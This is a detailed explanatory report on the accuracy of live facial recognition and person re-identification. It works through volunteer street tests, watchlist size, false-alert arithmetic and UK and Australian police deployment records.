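Gait recognition is better than face recognition at ranking candidates but worse at raising alerts. It usually ranks the right person near the top, but many strangers score just as high, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most true matches. The combined system puts the right person in the top 20 in 95.5% of searches, but even it misses nearly half of the people it should find when used for alerts.

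An FPIR of 1% would also be far too high for a busy street, where it would mean 500 false alerts per 50,000 strangers. Re-ID benchmarks are too small to measure much lower rates. Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*, ran each open-set test ten times, treating a random fifth of the people as strangers each time. One of their three benchmarks, MEVID, has 54 test subjects and 316 queries. Each run therefore has about 11 strangers and about 60 searches for them, so an FPIR of 1% would produce less than one false alert per run on average. That is enough searches to compare two methods, but too few to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

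### Volunteers in a real crowd

Testing live facial recognition in a street requires many known people to walk past real police cameras. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a study for the police by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used 401 volunteers. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. They mixed with the crowds at five police deployments in July and August 2022, four in London's West End and one in Cardiff. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, had collected the footage to test a rival product from NEC, and the laboratory ran Corsight's software on the same recordings.

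Each volunteer was to walk through the zone of recognition about ten times, wearing a badge that staff scanned to log each walk. Together they made 3,988 passes. They were told to walk normally and not to look down at a phone while approaching the camera. Volunteers could wear hats and sunglasses, and several did because the days were sunny.

The laboratory then ran the video against two watchlists. The first combined the volunteers' photographs with about 180,000 police custody images of roughly 116,000 other people. The TPIR is the share of passes that produced the right name. The second held only the custody images, so any match to a volunteer was false, and the FPIR is the share of passes that produced such a match. The footage also shows an estimated 132,000 members of the public, but the laboratory discarded alerts for them because it had no record of who they were.

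| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts in 3,988 passes | FPIR, 180,000 images | Expected FPIR, 18,000 images | Expected FPIR, 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | below 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |

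Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cuts false alerts from 48 to two and lowers TPIR by about seven points. Police have used a threshold of 55 in some deployments. These values apply only to Corsight's software, and the Met's current setting of 0.64 is on NEC's scale. According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), the best setting even for a single product depends on the conditions and the people being searched, so operators have to work it out again for each deployment.

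The TPIR of 89% is probably higher than a force would get with its own watchlist. Staff photographed the volunteers to custody standard on the day of filming, while a wanted person's photograph may be years old. Wanted people may also hide their faces or avoid the cameras, and the laboratory left this out to measure accuracy on faces the system does process. TPIR also varied with the place and day of filming.

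### How the watchlist's size changes the error rate

The laboratory measured FPIR only with 180,000 images and calculated the figures for shorter lists. A false alert needs just one photograph on the list to score above the threshold. If a stranger has a small chance q of matching any one photograph, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one match among N photographs is:

FPIR(N) = 1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ N × q

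The approximation holds as long as the result is small. At threshold 55, an FPIR of 0.17% over 180,000 photographs is equivalent to one false match in roughly 100 million comparisons. With 18,000 photographs, a stranger is compared with a tenth as many, and the risk of a false match drops to about 1 in 5,700. With 1,800, it is about 1 in 57,000. TPIR hardly changes, since it depends mainly on how well a wanted person's face matches their own photograph.

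The rule also depends on the shorter list being a typical sample of the longer one. The laboratory's custody images were evenly split by sex and among three ethnic groups, unlike a real watchlist. The mix of people on a list can affect which passers-by set off false alerts. In the test, false alerts were not evenly distributed across demographic groups.

The Metropolitan Police's watchlists have grown since February 2020, when one deployment used a list of almost 7,300 entries. The force's own log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), records 16,843 entries in January and 18,561 in mid-October. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, argues that the force seems to keep adding people to a base list instead of drawing up a new one for each place. The log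 partly supports this, because lists for different boroughs in the same week usually differ by a few dozen entries. However, the total sometimes falls, once to 14,874 for a deployment in Croydon.

### Twenty wanted people among 50,000

Suppose 50,000 people walk past the cameras in a day, 20 of them on a watchlist of 18,000 images. Precision follows from the two rates:

precision = W × TPIR / [W × TPIR + (P − W) × FPIR]

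Suppose 50,000 people pass the camera and 20 of them are on the list. At threshold 55, the system would correctly flag 89.3% of those on the list, or about 18 people. It would also wrongly flag one in 5,700 of the other 49,980, or about 9 people.

| Threshold | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision with 20 wanted people | Precision with 2 wanted people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 19 | 60 | 24% | 3% |
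| 50 | 18 | 26 | 41% | 7% |
| 55 | 18 | 9 | 67% | 17% |
| 60 | 17 | 2.5 | 87% | 41% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 means the software misses one more wanted person but falsely flags about 24 fewer strangers. If only two wanted people come by, the software works just as well as before, but correct alerts fall to about two while the number of false alerts stays the same. At threshold 55, precision then drops to 17%, so five out of six alerts point to the wrong person.

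The National Physical Laboratory notes that national police guidance suggests keeping FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. A system at that limit would raise 50 false alerts in this crowd. With 18 correct alerts, its precision would be about 26%, so a force can meet the guidance even when most of its alerts are wrong.

Nobody knows W in practice, and the length of the watchlist is a poor guide to it. At one Met deployment in July 2024, the watchlist held nearly 50 faces for every face the cameras scanned, according to Garbett, so almost all of the people on it must have been somewhere else.

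A shorter list reduces false alerts but does not necessarily improve precision. If police cut the list from 18,000 images to 1,800 at random, there would be about 0.9 false alerts instead of 9. But only about 2 of the 20 wanted passers-by would still be on the list, so precision would stay at 67%. Precision rises only if officers keep the people who are likely to be there. If all 20 stayed on the shorter list, precision would be about 95%.

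### Two days at Oxford Circus

On 27 February 2020, the Met put cameras on a van at Oxford Circus in central London. They scanned about 8,600 faces against a watchlist of almost 7,300 people, and the software raised eight alerts. Seven were wrong, according to official figures reported in *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London* (Dearden, 2020). Officers questioned five people the system had wrongly identified. The one correct alert led to the arrest of a woman wanted for failing to appear in court over a serious assault on an emergency worker.

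Seven false alerts are 87.5% of the eight alerts raised and 0.081% of the 8,600 faces scanned. Both figures are correct, but Big Brother Watch (2023), a group campaigning against live facial recognition, objects to the Met's use of the lower one. It points out that a force could scan 100,000 people, raise 17 false alerts and no correct ones, and still report an error rate of 0.017%.

That objection is sound, because a rate per face doesn't show how often officers approach the wrong person. But the share of alerts that are wrong is no better as a measure of the software, since it also depends on how many wanted people walk past. A Met spokesperson had told The Independent that tests indicated a 0.1% chance of a false alert for each passer-by not on the list. At that rate, 8,600 people would produce eight or nine false alerts, so the seven at Oxford Circus were roughly what the force should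 have expected. Most alerts were wrong mainly because few wanted people walked past.

The Metropolitan Police returned to Oxford Circus on 23 July 2026 with 18,100 images on its list. The cameras captured an estimated 50,465 faces, according to the force's log, which is close to the number in the worked example. The log records 12 alerts, 11 of them confirmed as correct and one listed as correct but unconfirmed. At the 2020 error rate, a crowd and list of this size would have produced around 100 false alerts. The difference probably comes from better software, a stricter threshold or both, but two days of data are not enough to separate the causes.

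The choice of denominator matters less when there are so few false alerts. POST's figures for the Met in 2024–25 amount to ten wrong alerts out of 2,077, or 0.0003% of faces. The choice can still matter on a single day, as at Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August 2026, when one of six alerts was false. That is 17% of the alerts but 0.03% of the 3,500 faces. The log's "false alert rate" column uses the number of faces, and at least one entry is miscalculated. One false alert among 12,308 faces in Uxbridge appears as 0.00008%, a hundredth of the true figure.

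A TPIR can't be calculated from a police log of this kind, because the log lists alerts but not the wanted people who walked past without triggering one. If it shows twelve correct alerts, the system may have found everyone on the list who passed that day or only half of them. Finding out requires a test with volunteers whose movements are recorded.

### What zero errors can prove

At threshold 63, none of the 3,988 passes in the laboratory's test set off a false alert. The true rate could still be above zero. If each pass has a chance p of causing a false alert, the chance of getting through n independent passes without one is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time:

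(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the result is called the rule of three. For 3,988 passes, the limit is 0.075% with 180,000 images, or about 1 in 13,000 with 18,000 images. The laboratory gives "less than 1 in 20,000" for this threshold. That estimate is reasonable because the expected rate at a threshold of 60 is 1 in 20,000, and a higher threshold cannot produce more false alerts. However, the rate at 60 is itself based on two alerts.

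Zero false alerts at a threshold of 63 is also close to the number expected from the results at lower thresholds. The laboratory found that raising the threshold by 3.5 roughly halves FPIR, so going from 60 to 63 should reduce two false alerts to about one. A test in which one false alert is expected will record none about a third of the time.

The rule of three assumes independent passes, but ten passes by the same volunteer aren't independent. If the software confuses her with somebody in the custody images once, it may well do so again. The seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from only three people. The National Physical Laboratory's averages for each group imply that one woman caused five of the alerts, on half of her ten walks. Without her, the measured FPIR would have been about 0.05% instead of 0.17%.

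The laboratory's standard errors reflect this clustering. With independent passes, the standard error at threshold 55 would be about 0.07%. The laboratory's figure, calculated from each person's own rate, is 0.13%. Nearly twice the standard error means nearly four times the variance, so the 3,988 passes carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The calculation is rough because it depends on the same three people, but it shows how quickly the guarantee weakens:

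| Assumption about repeated passes | Effective number of trials | Upper limit with 18,000 images | False alerts at that limit, 50,000 passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pass is independent | 3,988 | 1 in 13,000 | 4 |
| As clustered as at threshold 55 | about 1,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 15 |
| Only the number of people counts | 401 | 1 in 1,300 | 37 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate is probably much lower. The trend from the lower thresholds suggests about 1 in 36,000. All three limits meet the standard of 1 in 1,000, but even at the strictest setting in the table, the test cannot rule out a dozen false alerts on a busy day.

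The watchlist of 180,000 only partly makes up for the small number of volunteers. It gives each volunteer's face ten times as many chances of a false match as a list of 18,000 would, which makes rare errors visible. But it adds no volunteers, and 401 people may not include anyone whom the software often confuses with others. People on the watchlist also differ in how often they are mistaken for someone else. Yao and colleagues describe gallery members who attract high scores from strangers and would cause a disproportionate share of false alerts under a single threshold. They correct for this by comparing each person's score with that person's scores against non-matching pictures.

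A street deployment has the opposite strengths. The force recorded no false alerts among 50,465 faces at Oxford Circus in 2026, most of which presumably belonged to different people. That puts the upper limit on the false alert rate for that day at about 1 in 17,000. But the force did not know who all of these people were, and it left one alert unconfirmed.

### Why NIST's results look so much better

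Vendors often cite much higher accuracy from NIST's tests. In August 2026, the French-owned supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in most scenarios of NIST's current identification test, including searches of police portraits against a gallery of 12 million people. On images from visa and border checks, it reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* put IDEMIA's score on the 12-million portrait test at 99.88%.

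Image quality explains much of the difference. NIST attributed the low error rates in its 2020 results to mostly excellent portraits of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The UK police standard for such portraits requires the person to look straight at the camera, indoors, in even light and against a plain grey background. Street cameras photograph passers-by without these controls. Even among NIST's images, at least 5% posed a problem that matters for live use. NIST (2019) found that the right person often ranked first for these images, but with a score too low to tell true matches from false ones without a human check.

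NIST's video tests give quite different results. The 2025 evaluation used footage taken from long distances or raised positions, including drones, and one frontal photograph of each enrolled person. Liu and colleagues report that at an FPIR of 1%, FarSight missed 32% of the people it should have found, and two leading commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The gallery included at most about 1,100 people.

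At a similar FPIR of 1.2%, Corsight's software missed only about 6% of the volunteers on London and Cardiff streets, with a watchlist more than 150 times as large. The comparison is only approximate because both the software and the footage differed. Even so, accuracy on a well-lit street, with cameras set up for faces, is much closer to accuracy on police portraits than on footage from a distant rooftop.

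## What crowds and unfamiliar cameras do to accuracy

Suppose the woman in the green coat reaches the station at rush hour. People keep walking in front of her, her face shows for only a few frames at a time, and several other passengers are wearing green. In *Evolution of ReID*, Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) point out that posture, viewpoint and lighting can make one person look quite different from picture to picture, while different people can look very much alike. A crowd makes it more likely that a system will miss a match because a person's appearance varies, or make a false one because two people look alike.

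### When something blocks the view

Researchers call a blocked view occlusion. The usual benchmark for it is Occluded-Duke, a rearrangement of DukeMTMC, which is footage from eight cameras at Duke University. All 2,210 queries show a partly hidden person, and the gallery holds 17,661 full-body pictures. *DPM++* (2026) describes a system designed for this problem. Its rank-1 accuracy falls from 91.4% on the ordinary version of the dataset to 76.9% on the occluded one, and its mAP falls from 83.9% to 67.2%. The six-stripe design's rank-1 accuracy drops much further, from 81.8% to 42.6%, probably because a stripe at waist height may contain a suitcase instead of a waist.

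DPM++ estimates which numbers in an embedding remain reliable and gives the others less weight in the comparison. The weighting adds only about one point of rank-1 accuracy. Pasting obstacles from other photographs over the people in the training set helped more, raising the accuracy of a version without the weighting from 71.2% to 75.2%.

With a fixed threshold, occlusion mainly causes missed matches, because the hidden parts of the body cannot add to the score. The benchmark is easier than a real crowd because its gallery pictures show whole bodies. On a packed platform, one camera may record a woman's head and shoulders and the next only her coat and bag, which leaves very little to compare.

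If another person partly blocks the camera's view of someone, the software may match the wrong person. *PoseTrackReID* (2020) notes that common re-ID datasets consist of tight crops that mostly show one person, and that a crop with several people is ambiguous. It introduces a dataset made from videos of groups to study such cases. In a queue, a box around a woman may include half of the man beside her, so the embedding describes both of them and may match later pictures of him. A reviewer could easily accept that match because he is in the original picture. Some newer systems let the operator mark points on the intended person's body.

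### Small, blurred or seen from above

At low resolution, the details that distinguish two similar coats disappear, which causes misses at a strict threshold and false matches at a loose one. GRID, a set of 1,275 pictures from eight cameras in an underground station, is a common low-resolution test, although Balasubramanian also attributes its difficulty to poor lighting and severe occlusion. CLIP-ReID, the version of CLIP trained for matching people, scores 38.6% mAP on it. *VReID-XFD* (2026) reports on a competition for matching people in video from extreme distances.

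A steep camera angle hides the face and makes the body look shorter. AG-VPReID 2025, another competition, focuses on this problem by comparing video from the air with video from the ground. Even a change in the direction someone faces makes matching harder. Song and colleagues tested one network on pictures from Market-1501 and measured 84.1% mAP when everyone faced the camera, 84.3% when everyone stood side-on, and 68.3% when the set mixed front, side and back views. Mixed views lead to misses and to false matches between strangers who face the same way.

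Motion blur smears the picture in one direction. *In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026) tested it separately from poor focus and image noise, using systems that adjust themselves to new footage as they run. One of them, SHOT, trains on its own predictions as if they were correct. Under motion blur, its two accuracy scores fell to 1.9% and 4.9%. According to the paper, blur makes many of the early predictions wrong, so the system learns from its mistakes as if they were correct answers. An operator who expects software to adapt to a difficult camera by itself could therefore end up with a less accurate system than before.

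### The same clothes on different people

Uniforms, team shirts and dark winter coats cause false matches because they remove the differences that body models rely on most. *Black Re-ID* (2020) introduced a benchmark of people dressed in black and a method that focuses on the head and shoulders. Another dataset shows footballers in team kit. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) covers people whose clothing hides much of the body and hair, and CLIP-ReID scores only 13.9% mAP on it in Balasubramanian's tests. The pictures also include severe occlusion, abrupt changes of light and unusual viewpoints, so clothing only partly explains that score.

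### Different clothes on the same person

A change of clothes causes a missed match and can cause a false one too, if somebody else is dressed as the wanted person was before. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning (2026)* tested one model on people in the same clothes and in different ones:

| Benchmark | What it contains | Rank-1, same clothes | Rank-1, changed clothes | mAP, changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
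| PRCC | 221 people, three cameras, two outfits each | 100% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| LTCC | 152 people, up to 14 outfits each | 89.2% | 53.6% | 27.2% |
| VC-Clothes | 512 characters from a video game | 95.7% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

Accuracy falls by about six points for video-game characters and by more than 30 for real people, so computer-generated tests are a poor guide to the size of the loss. On DeepChange, a dataset from 17 outdoor surveillance cameras that mixes changed and unchanged clothes, the model ranks a correct match first in 54.5% of searches and has a mean average precision (mAP) of 22.7%.

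The operator has to tell this model whether the person has changed clothes. With the wrong setting, rank-1 accuracy for people who have changed clothes falls by about six points on PRCC and three to four on LTCC. In a real search the operator usually will not know, and the model has a neutral setting for such cases.

Dominguez-Dager and colleagues tested their combined system, in which a vision-language model judges a shortlist, on the office recordings. It ranked the right person first in 76.1% of searches across cameras within one session, but in only 57.0% across different days, when people had changed clothes.

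### Tracks that switch people

All these tests start from correctly labelled images, each cropped to one person. A live system has to produce these itself, and its tracker can mistake one person for another when they cross paths. MOT20 is the standard benchmark for tracking in crowded scenes, and recent work such as *Persistent Identity in Person Tracking* (2026) still cites it.

Switching from one person to another partway through a track can do more damage than a bad picture because software often averages the embeddings over a track. Suppose a track switches from a woman to a man halfway through its frames. Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of zero, so the system would never confuse their pictures, but the average has a similarity of 0.71 to both. With a threshold of 0.7, the track matches both people, and with a threshold of 0.8 it matches neither.

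Occlusion can also split a track in two. In the National Physical Laboratory's street test, a single walk past the cameras sometimes produced several appearances in the results. Staff combined these before calculating the error rates, using a log of when each volunteer had walked past, which a police force doesn't have for the public.

### Cameras the model has never seen

Balasubramanian compared 11 models on nine datasets in January 2026. Three of the models illustrate the main results: CLIP-ReID, which was trained on the MSMT17 dataset; OSNet, a small network built for re-identification; and SigLIP2, a general model trained on captioned pictures but not for re-identification.

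| Dataset | Setting | CLIP-ReID (mAP, %) | OSNet (mAP, %) | SigLIP2 (mAP, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | Campus, indoors and outdoors | 66.2 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| DukeMTMC | Campus | 58.3 | 19.6 | 9.1 |
| Market-1501 | Campus | 50.6 | 83.6 | 5.7 |
| PKU-ReID | Campus, outdoors | 43.7 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| CUHK03 | Campus | 39.8 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| GRID | Underground station | 38.6 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| LaST | Films | 16.3 | 2.7 | 13.7 |
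| IUSReID | Modest attire | 13.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| CelebReID | Press photographs of celebrities | 7.9 | 3.1 | 14.2 |

OSNet has the highest score in the table and one of the lowest. The paper lists MSMT17 as the training set for the specialised models, but OSNet's scores make sense only if it was trained on Market-1501, and Balasubramanian attributes them to OSNet becoming too specialised to that dataset. SigLIP2 beats CLIP-ReID only on the celebrities, probably because its training pictures included many of them. SigLIP2's low scores elsewhere are less certain, because the same study's figure for untrained CLIP on Market-1501 is far below what other researchers measured.

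Scores on different datasets are not strictly comparable, since each gallery has its own size and difficulty, so it is fairer to keep the test fixed and change the training. *DPM++* reports that CLIP-ReID scores 89.6% on Market-1501 and 82.5% on DukeMTMC after training on pictures from the same cameras. Balasubramanian's version, trained on pictures from other cameras, scores 50.6% and 58.3%. The design is the same, so most of the loss of 39 and 24 points must come from unfamiliar surroundings.

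A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 90% and deliver 50% in the buyer's station. Market-1501 is a particularly weak basis for a sales claim because, as Asperti and colleagues note, it and DukeMTMC each show one campus over a short period in which people's clothes hardly change. Duke University has withdrawn its dataset, though researchers still publish results on it.

Accuracy also varies between versions of the same method. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* lists DIFFER at 15.6% mAP on LTCC, about half the 31.6% given earlier, for a version using the same underlying network as the paper's own model. A buyer needs to know which version the vendor tested, which cameras supplied the training pictures and whether the test used different cameras. A trial on the buyer's own cameras, with people whose routes are known, would be better evidence than the vendor's answers. Subtracting each camera's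 average from the embeddings, as described earlier, would recover only some of the lost accuracy.

### The same street on different days

Live facial recognition also varies with the site. The National Physical Laboratory's results for Corsight's software at threshold 55 differ significantly between its five filming days:

| Day in 2022 | Place | Estimated crowd per hour | Volunteers | TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
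| 7 July | Oxford Street | 3,400 | 71 | 84.2% |
| 14 July | Oxford Street | 4,400 | 60 | 91.0% |
| 16 July | Oxford Street | 4,800 | 89 | 85.4% |
| 28 July | Piccadilly Circus | 4,000 | 136 | 93.3% |
| 13 August | Cardiff, Queen Street | 1,600 | 45 | 91.2% |

The software missed 15.8% of passes on the worst day and 6.7% on the best. On Oxford Street alone, it missed between 9% and 16%, depending on the day, so location cannot explain all of the variation. Different volunteers took part each day, and some people are harder to recognise than others. The difference between 7 and 14 July is only slightly more than twice its standard error, so part of it may be due to chance.

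The number of passers-by does not explain the pattern. Cardiff had almost the same TPIR as Oxford Street on 14 July, with about a third of the traffic. But even the busiest day brought only 1.3 people per second past two cameras. Hourly traffic is also a poor measure of crowding, because many people can pass in an hour while walking well apart.

The laboratory counted a pass as a miss if the software never registered the volunteer's face, so the results include some people whom the real crowd blocked from view. The laboratory made this less common by telling volunteers not to look at their phones or bunch into one large group, though they could walk in pairs and talk. The test did not focus on people who hide their faces, and because all five days were sunny, the results don't cover rain or darkness.

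At a packed festival, people stand shoulder to shoulder, look at their phones and turn towards the stage. The street test doesn't show how often a camera would get a usable view of a face there. If it got one for only half of the people on the list who were present, a TPIR of 89% among visible faces would mean identifying about 45% of them.

The force might not notice these missed faces from its alert log. Faces that the software never registers cannot cause false alerts either, so correct and false alerts would both fall by half. Alert precision would stay the same as on a quiet street, even while the system missed most of the people the force was looking for. Partly hidden faces that the software does process may produce a different rate of false matches. A force would probably do better with cameras at an entrance gate, where people pass one at a time, than with cameras facing the stage.

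### Twenty-five million pairs

A watchlist system compares each passer-by with a fixed list, so doubling the crowd doubles the number of comparisons. Re-ID across a camera network compares passers-by with one another, so doubling the crowd at every camera quadruples it. If two cameras each record 5,000 people, there are 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million possible pairs. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the software would create about 250 false links. With 10,000 people at each camera, it would create about 1,000. Ten cameras with 5,000 people each form 45 camera pairs and would produce more than 11,000 false links.

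The effect of 250 false links depends on how many people passed both cameras. If all 5,000 did and the software found 90% of them, it would make 4,500 true links, and about 95% of all links would be right. If only 200 did, it would make 180 true links at the same rate, and most of the links would be wrong.

A single search produces far fewer false links. An investigator looking for one woman among 5,000 people at the next camera should expect 0.05 false links, or one in every 20 searches. The same software can therefore work quite well for a single search even if it maps everyone's movements poorly.

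Even a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 is hard to achieve without missing many people. FarSight, the long-range system described earlier, missed 32% of people in NIST's video test at roughly that rate, even though it could use their faces. Its FPIR was 1%, or about one false match per 110,000 comparisons if the gallery held 1,100 people. Station cameras are closer to people and should do better, but how much better is unclear.

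The rate is also an average over all pairs, and the software will confuse people who dress alike more often than that. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 people at each camera are stewards in identical jackets. They form 250,000 pairs. If the software confuses one in 1,000 of them, it adds another 250 false links.

### What time and distance can rule out

The software can use walking times between cameras to discard most pairs before comparing images. At 1 to 2 metres per second, someone who leaves one camera's view reaches another camera 200 metres away 100 to 200 seconds later, so the software only needs to compare them with people who arrive in that window.

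The benefit depends on how many people arrive in the window. This calculation keeps 5,000 people at each camera and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000:

| Conditions | Candidates per person | Pairs compared | False links |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 5,000 | 25 million | 250 |
| Steady flow over five hours, normal walking | 28 | 140,000 | 1.4 |
| Steady flow over ten minutes, normal walking | 830 | 4.2 million | 42 |
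| Steady flow over ten minutes, slow and uneven walking | 4,400 | 22 million | 220 |

The time limit removes more than 99% of the false links on a quiet afternoon, but about 83% when a concert ends and the same number of people leave within ten minutes. People in a dense crowd also walk at different speeds. If some manage 1.5 metres per second and others only 0.3, the window widens to almost nine minutes and includes nearly everyone. The operator could keep it narrow, but would then miss anyone who was stuck in the crowd or stopped to buy a drink.

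The order in which people walk can narrow the search further. *Key Person Aided Re-identification in Partially Ordered Pedestrian Set (2018)* proposes finding the most distinctive people first. If a woman in a red dress passed the first camera 20 seconds before the person being sought, the software finds her at the second camera and looks for that person about 20 seconds behind her. This works along a corridor where people keep roughly the same order. In a dense crowd, people overtake and stop, and others may hide the red dress.

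Time limits do not help distinguish people who look alike and travel together. A group of supporters in the same shirts reaches each camera at the same time, so each member remains a plausible match for the others.

### Five hand-overs

To reconstruct the woman's route, the software has to pick her up again at each new camera. If it gets each hand-over right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting five in a row right is:

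0.9⁵ = 0.59

So 41% of such routes contain at least one error. If each hand-over were 95% reliable, 77% of routes would be entirely correct. Getting 90% of routes entirely correct would require each hand-over to be about 98% reliable.

DPM++'s rank-1 accuracies give a rough idea of how occlusion would affect following a person from camera to camera. Multiplying the accuracy across five matches gives a 64% chance of getting all five right at 91.4%, and a 27% chance at 76.9%. A real system could do better by using time limits, or worse because the right person is always in a benchmark's gallery but may be missing from a station's.

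Errors are unlikely to be independent, since clothing that is easy to confuse at one camera is usually easy to confuse at the next. Suppose half of the passengers dress so distinctively that every hand-over between cameras works, while the other half wear ordinary dark coats and each of their hand-overs works 80% of the time. The average success rate per hand-over is still 90%. Over five hand-overs, the system would get 66% of all routes right, more than the 59% expected if errors were independent, but only 33% of the routes of people in dark coats.

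A missed link between sightings only ends the route early. A false link is worse because the rest of the route then follows a stranger. Comparing each new sighting with the first picture as well as the latest one makes this error easier to catch, unless the two people are dressed alike.

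## What police deployments have recorded

Police forces that use live facial recognition usually publish how many faces their cameras scanned, how many alerts the software raised and how many arrests followed. Early results were poor, but recent ones are far better. Error records for body matching are scarce.

### Cardiff and the first London trials

At the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, South Wales Police's software flagged 2,470 people, but only 173 of the matches were correct, according to The Verge Today, so 93% of the alerts were wrong. At 14 other events, 61 of 215 alerts were correct. In a press release, the force cited 2,000 positive matches and 450 arrests in nine months. Those totals probably included searches of stored images, because Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025) reported that more than 150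 live deployments since 2017 had led to only 93 arrests.

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten trials in London over about three years, two of them at Notting Hill Carnival (The Register, 2019). It commissioned a review from two University of Essex researchers, who observed the last six trials, between June 2018 and February 2019, and published *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). Only eight of 42 matches were correct, according to *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019). The researchers urged the Met to stop testing, and the Met attacked their findings. Forty-two matches is a small sample, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the share of correct matches is well under half. A low share can partly reflect how few wanted people walk past, as explained earlier, but officers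 still had to deal with the wrong matches.

### The record since 2023

Most of the recent data come from London. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) summarises a Metropolitan Police report on 203 deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The force's log lists about 295 more between 6 January and 16 October 2026, including eight at Notting Hill Carnival, a two-day street festival.

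In Croydon, south London, the Met fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street instead of using a van. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (Metropolitan Police, 2026) reports the results. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, put cameras on station concourses. Big Brother Watch (2026), in *1 false alert, 0 matches*, gives the figures up to June, and *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) gives later ones.

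The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes the largest trial outside Britain in this record, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. Biometric Update reported two smaller British records, one from Essex Police (*Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, 2025) and one from an immigration trial at a Welsh ferry port (*No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*).

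| Place | Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Sept 2024–Sept 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 | Jacques |
| London | 6 Jan–16 Oct 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 2,880 | 17 | about 1,500 | Metropolitan Police |
| Notting Hill Carnival | 30–31 Aug 2026 | about 292,700 | 221 | 1 | 129 | Metropolitan Police |
| Croydon, fixed cameras | Oct 2025–March 2026 | over 470,000 | not given | 1 | 173 | Metropolitan Police |
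| London railway stations | Feb–June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Big Brother Watch |
| London railway stations | Feb–Sept 2026 | over 500,000 | not given | 1 | 0 | Liang |
| Western Australia | 22 June–31 Oct 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 122 | Western Australia Police Force |
| Essex | Oct 2023–Feb 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | not given | Biometric Update |
| Holyhead port | Nov 2025 | about 7,500 | not given | 0 | 1 | Biometric Update |

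The rows overlap, so adding them together would count some deployments twice. The London totals for 2026, which are sums of the log's entries, include the Carnival and the second half of the Croydon pilot. The later railway figures include the earlier ones.

False alerts were rare everywhere. In 2026 the Met recorded one false alert per 273,000 faces, and 0.6% of its alerts were false. Western Australia recorded one per 153,000 faces, and 3% of its alerts were false. The difference in false alerts per face may be chance, since Western Australia had nine and would have had about five at the Met's rate. False alerts made up a larger share in Western Australia mainly because its cameras raised about a third as many correct alerts per face as the Met's.

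The Holyhead trial met its target for false alerts but was too small to confirm a rate as low as London's. Its organisers aimed for a rate of at most 0.1%, which would have allowed seven or eight false alerts among 7,500 faces. There were none, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.04% by the rule of three.

The number of alerts depends heavily on the watchlist and the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, Western Australian police scanned 223,749 faces and got 15 alerts, or one per 15,000 faces. At the 2026 Carnival, the Met got one alert per 1,300 faces. Both forces use software from the Japanese company NEC, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) and the Met's test reports, so the supplier does not explain the difference. Most of it is probably due to London's watchlist of over 18,000 images and a different kind of crowd.

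British police forces scanned 8.6 million faces in a year, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

### Why false alerts became rarer

The Met's false alert rate per face across 2026 was about 220 times lower than at Oxford Circus in February 2020, even though the watchlist was about two and a half times as long in 2026. One day in 2020 is a weak baseline, but chance cannot explain a difference that large.

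Better software and stricter settings are the most likely causes. Every entry in the Met's 2026 log shows a threshold of 0.64. Jacques reported that in the previous year the minimum was 0.6 and the usual setting was 0.64. The published counts do not separate the effect of the threshold from that of the algorithm, because nobody has run the old software at the new setting on the same crowd.

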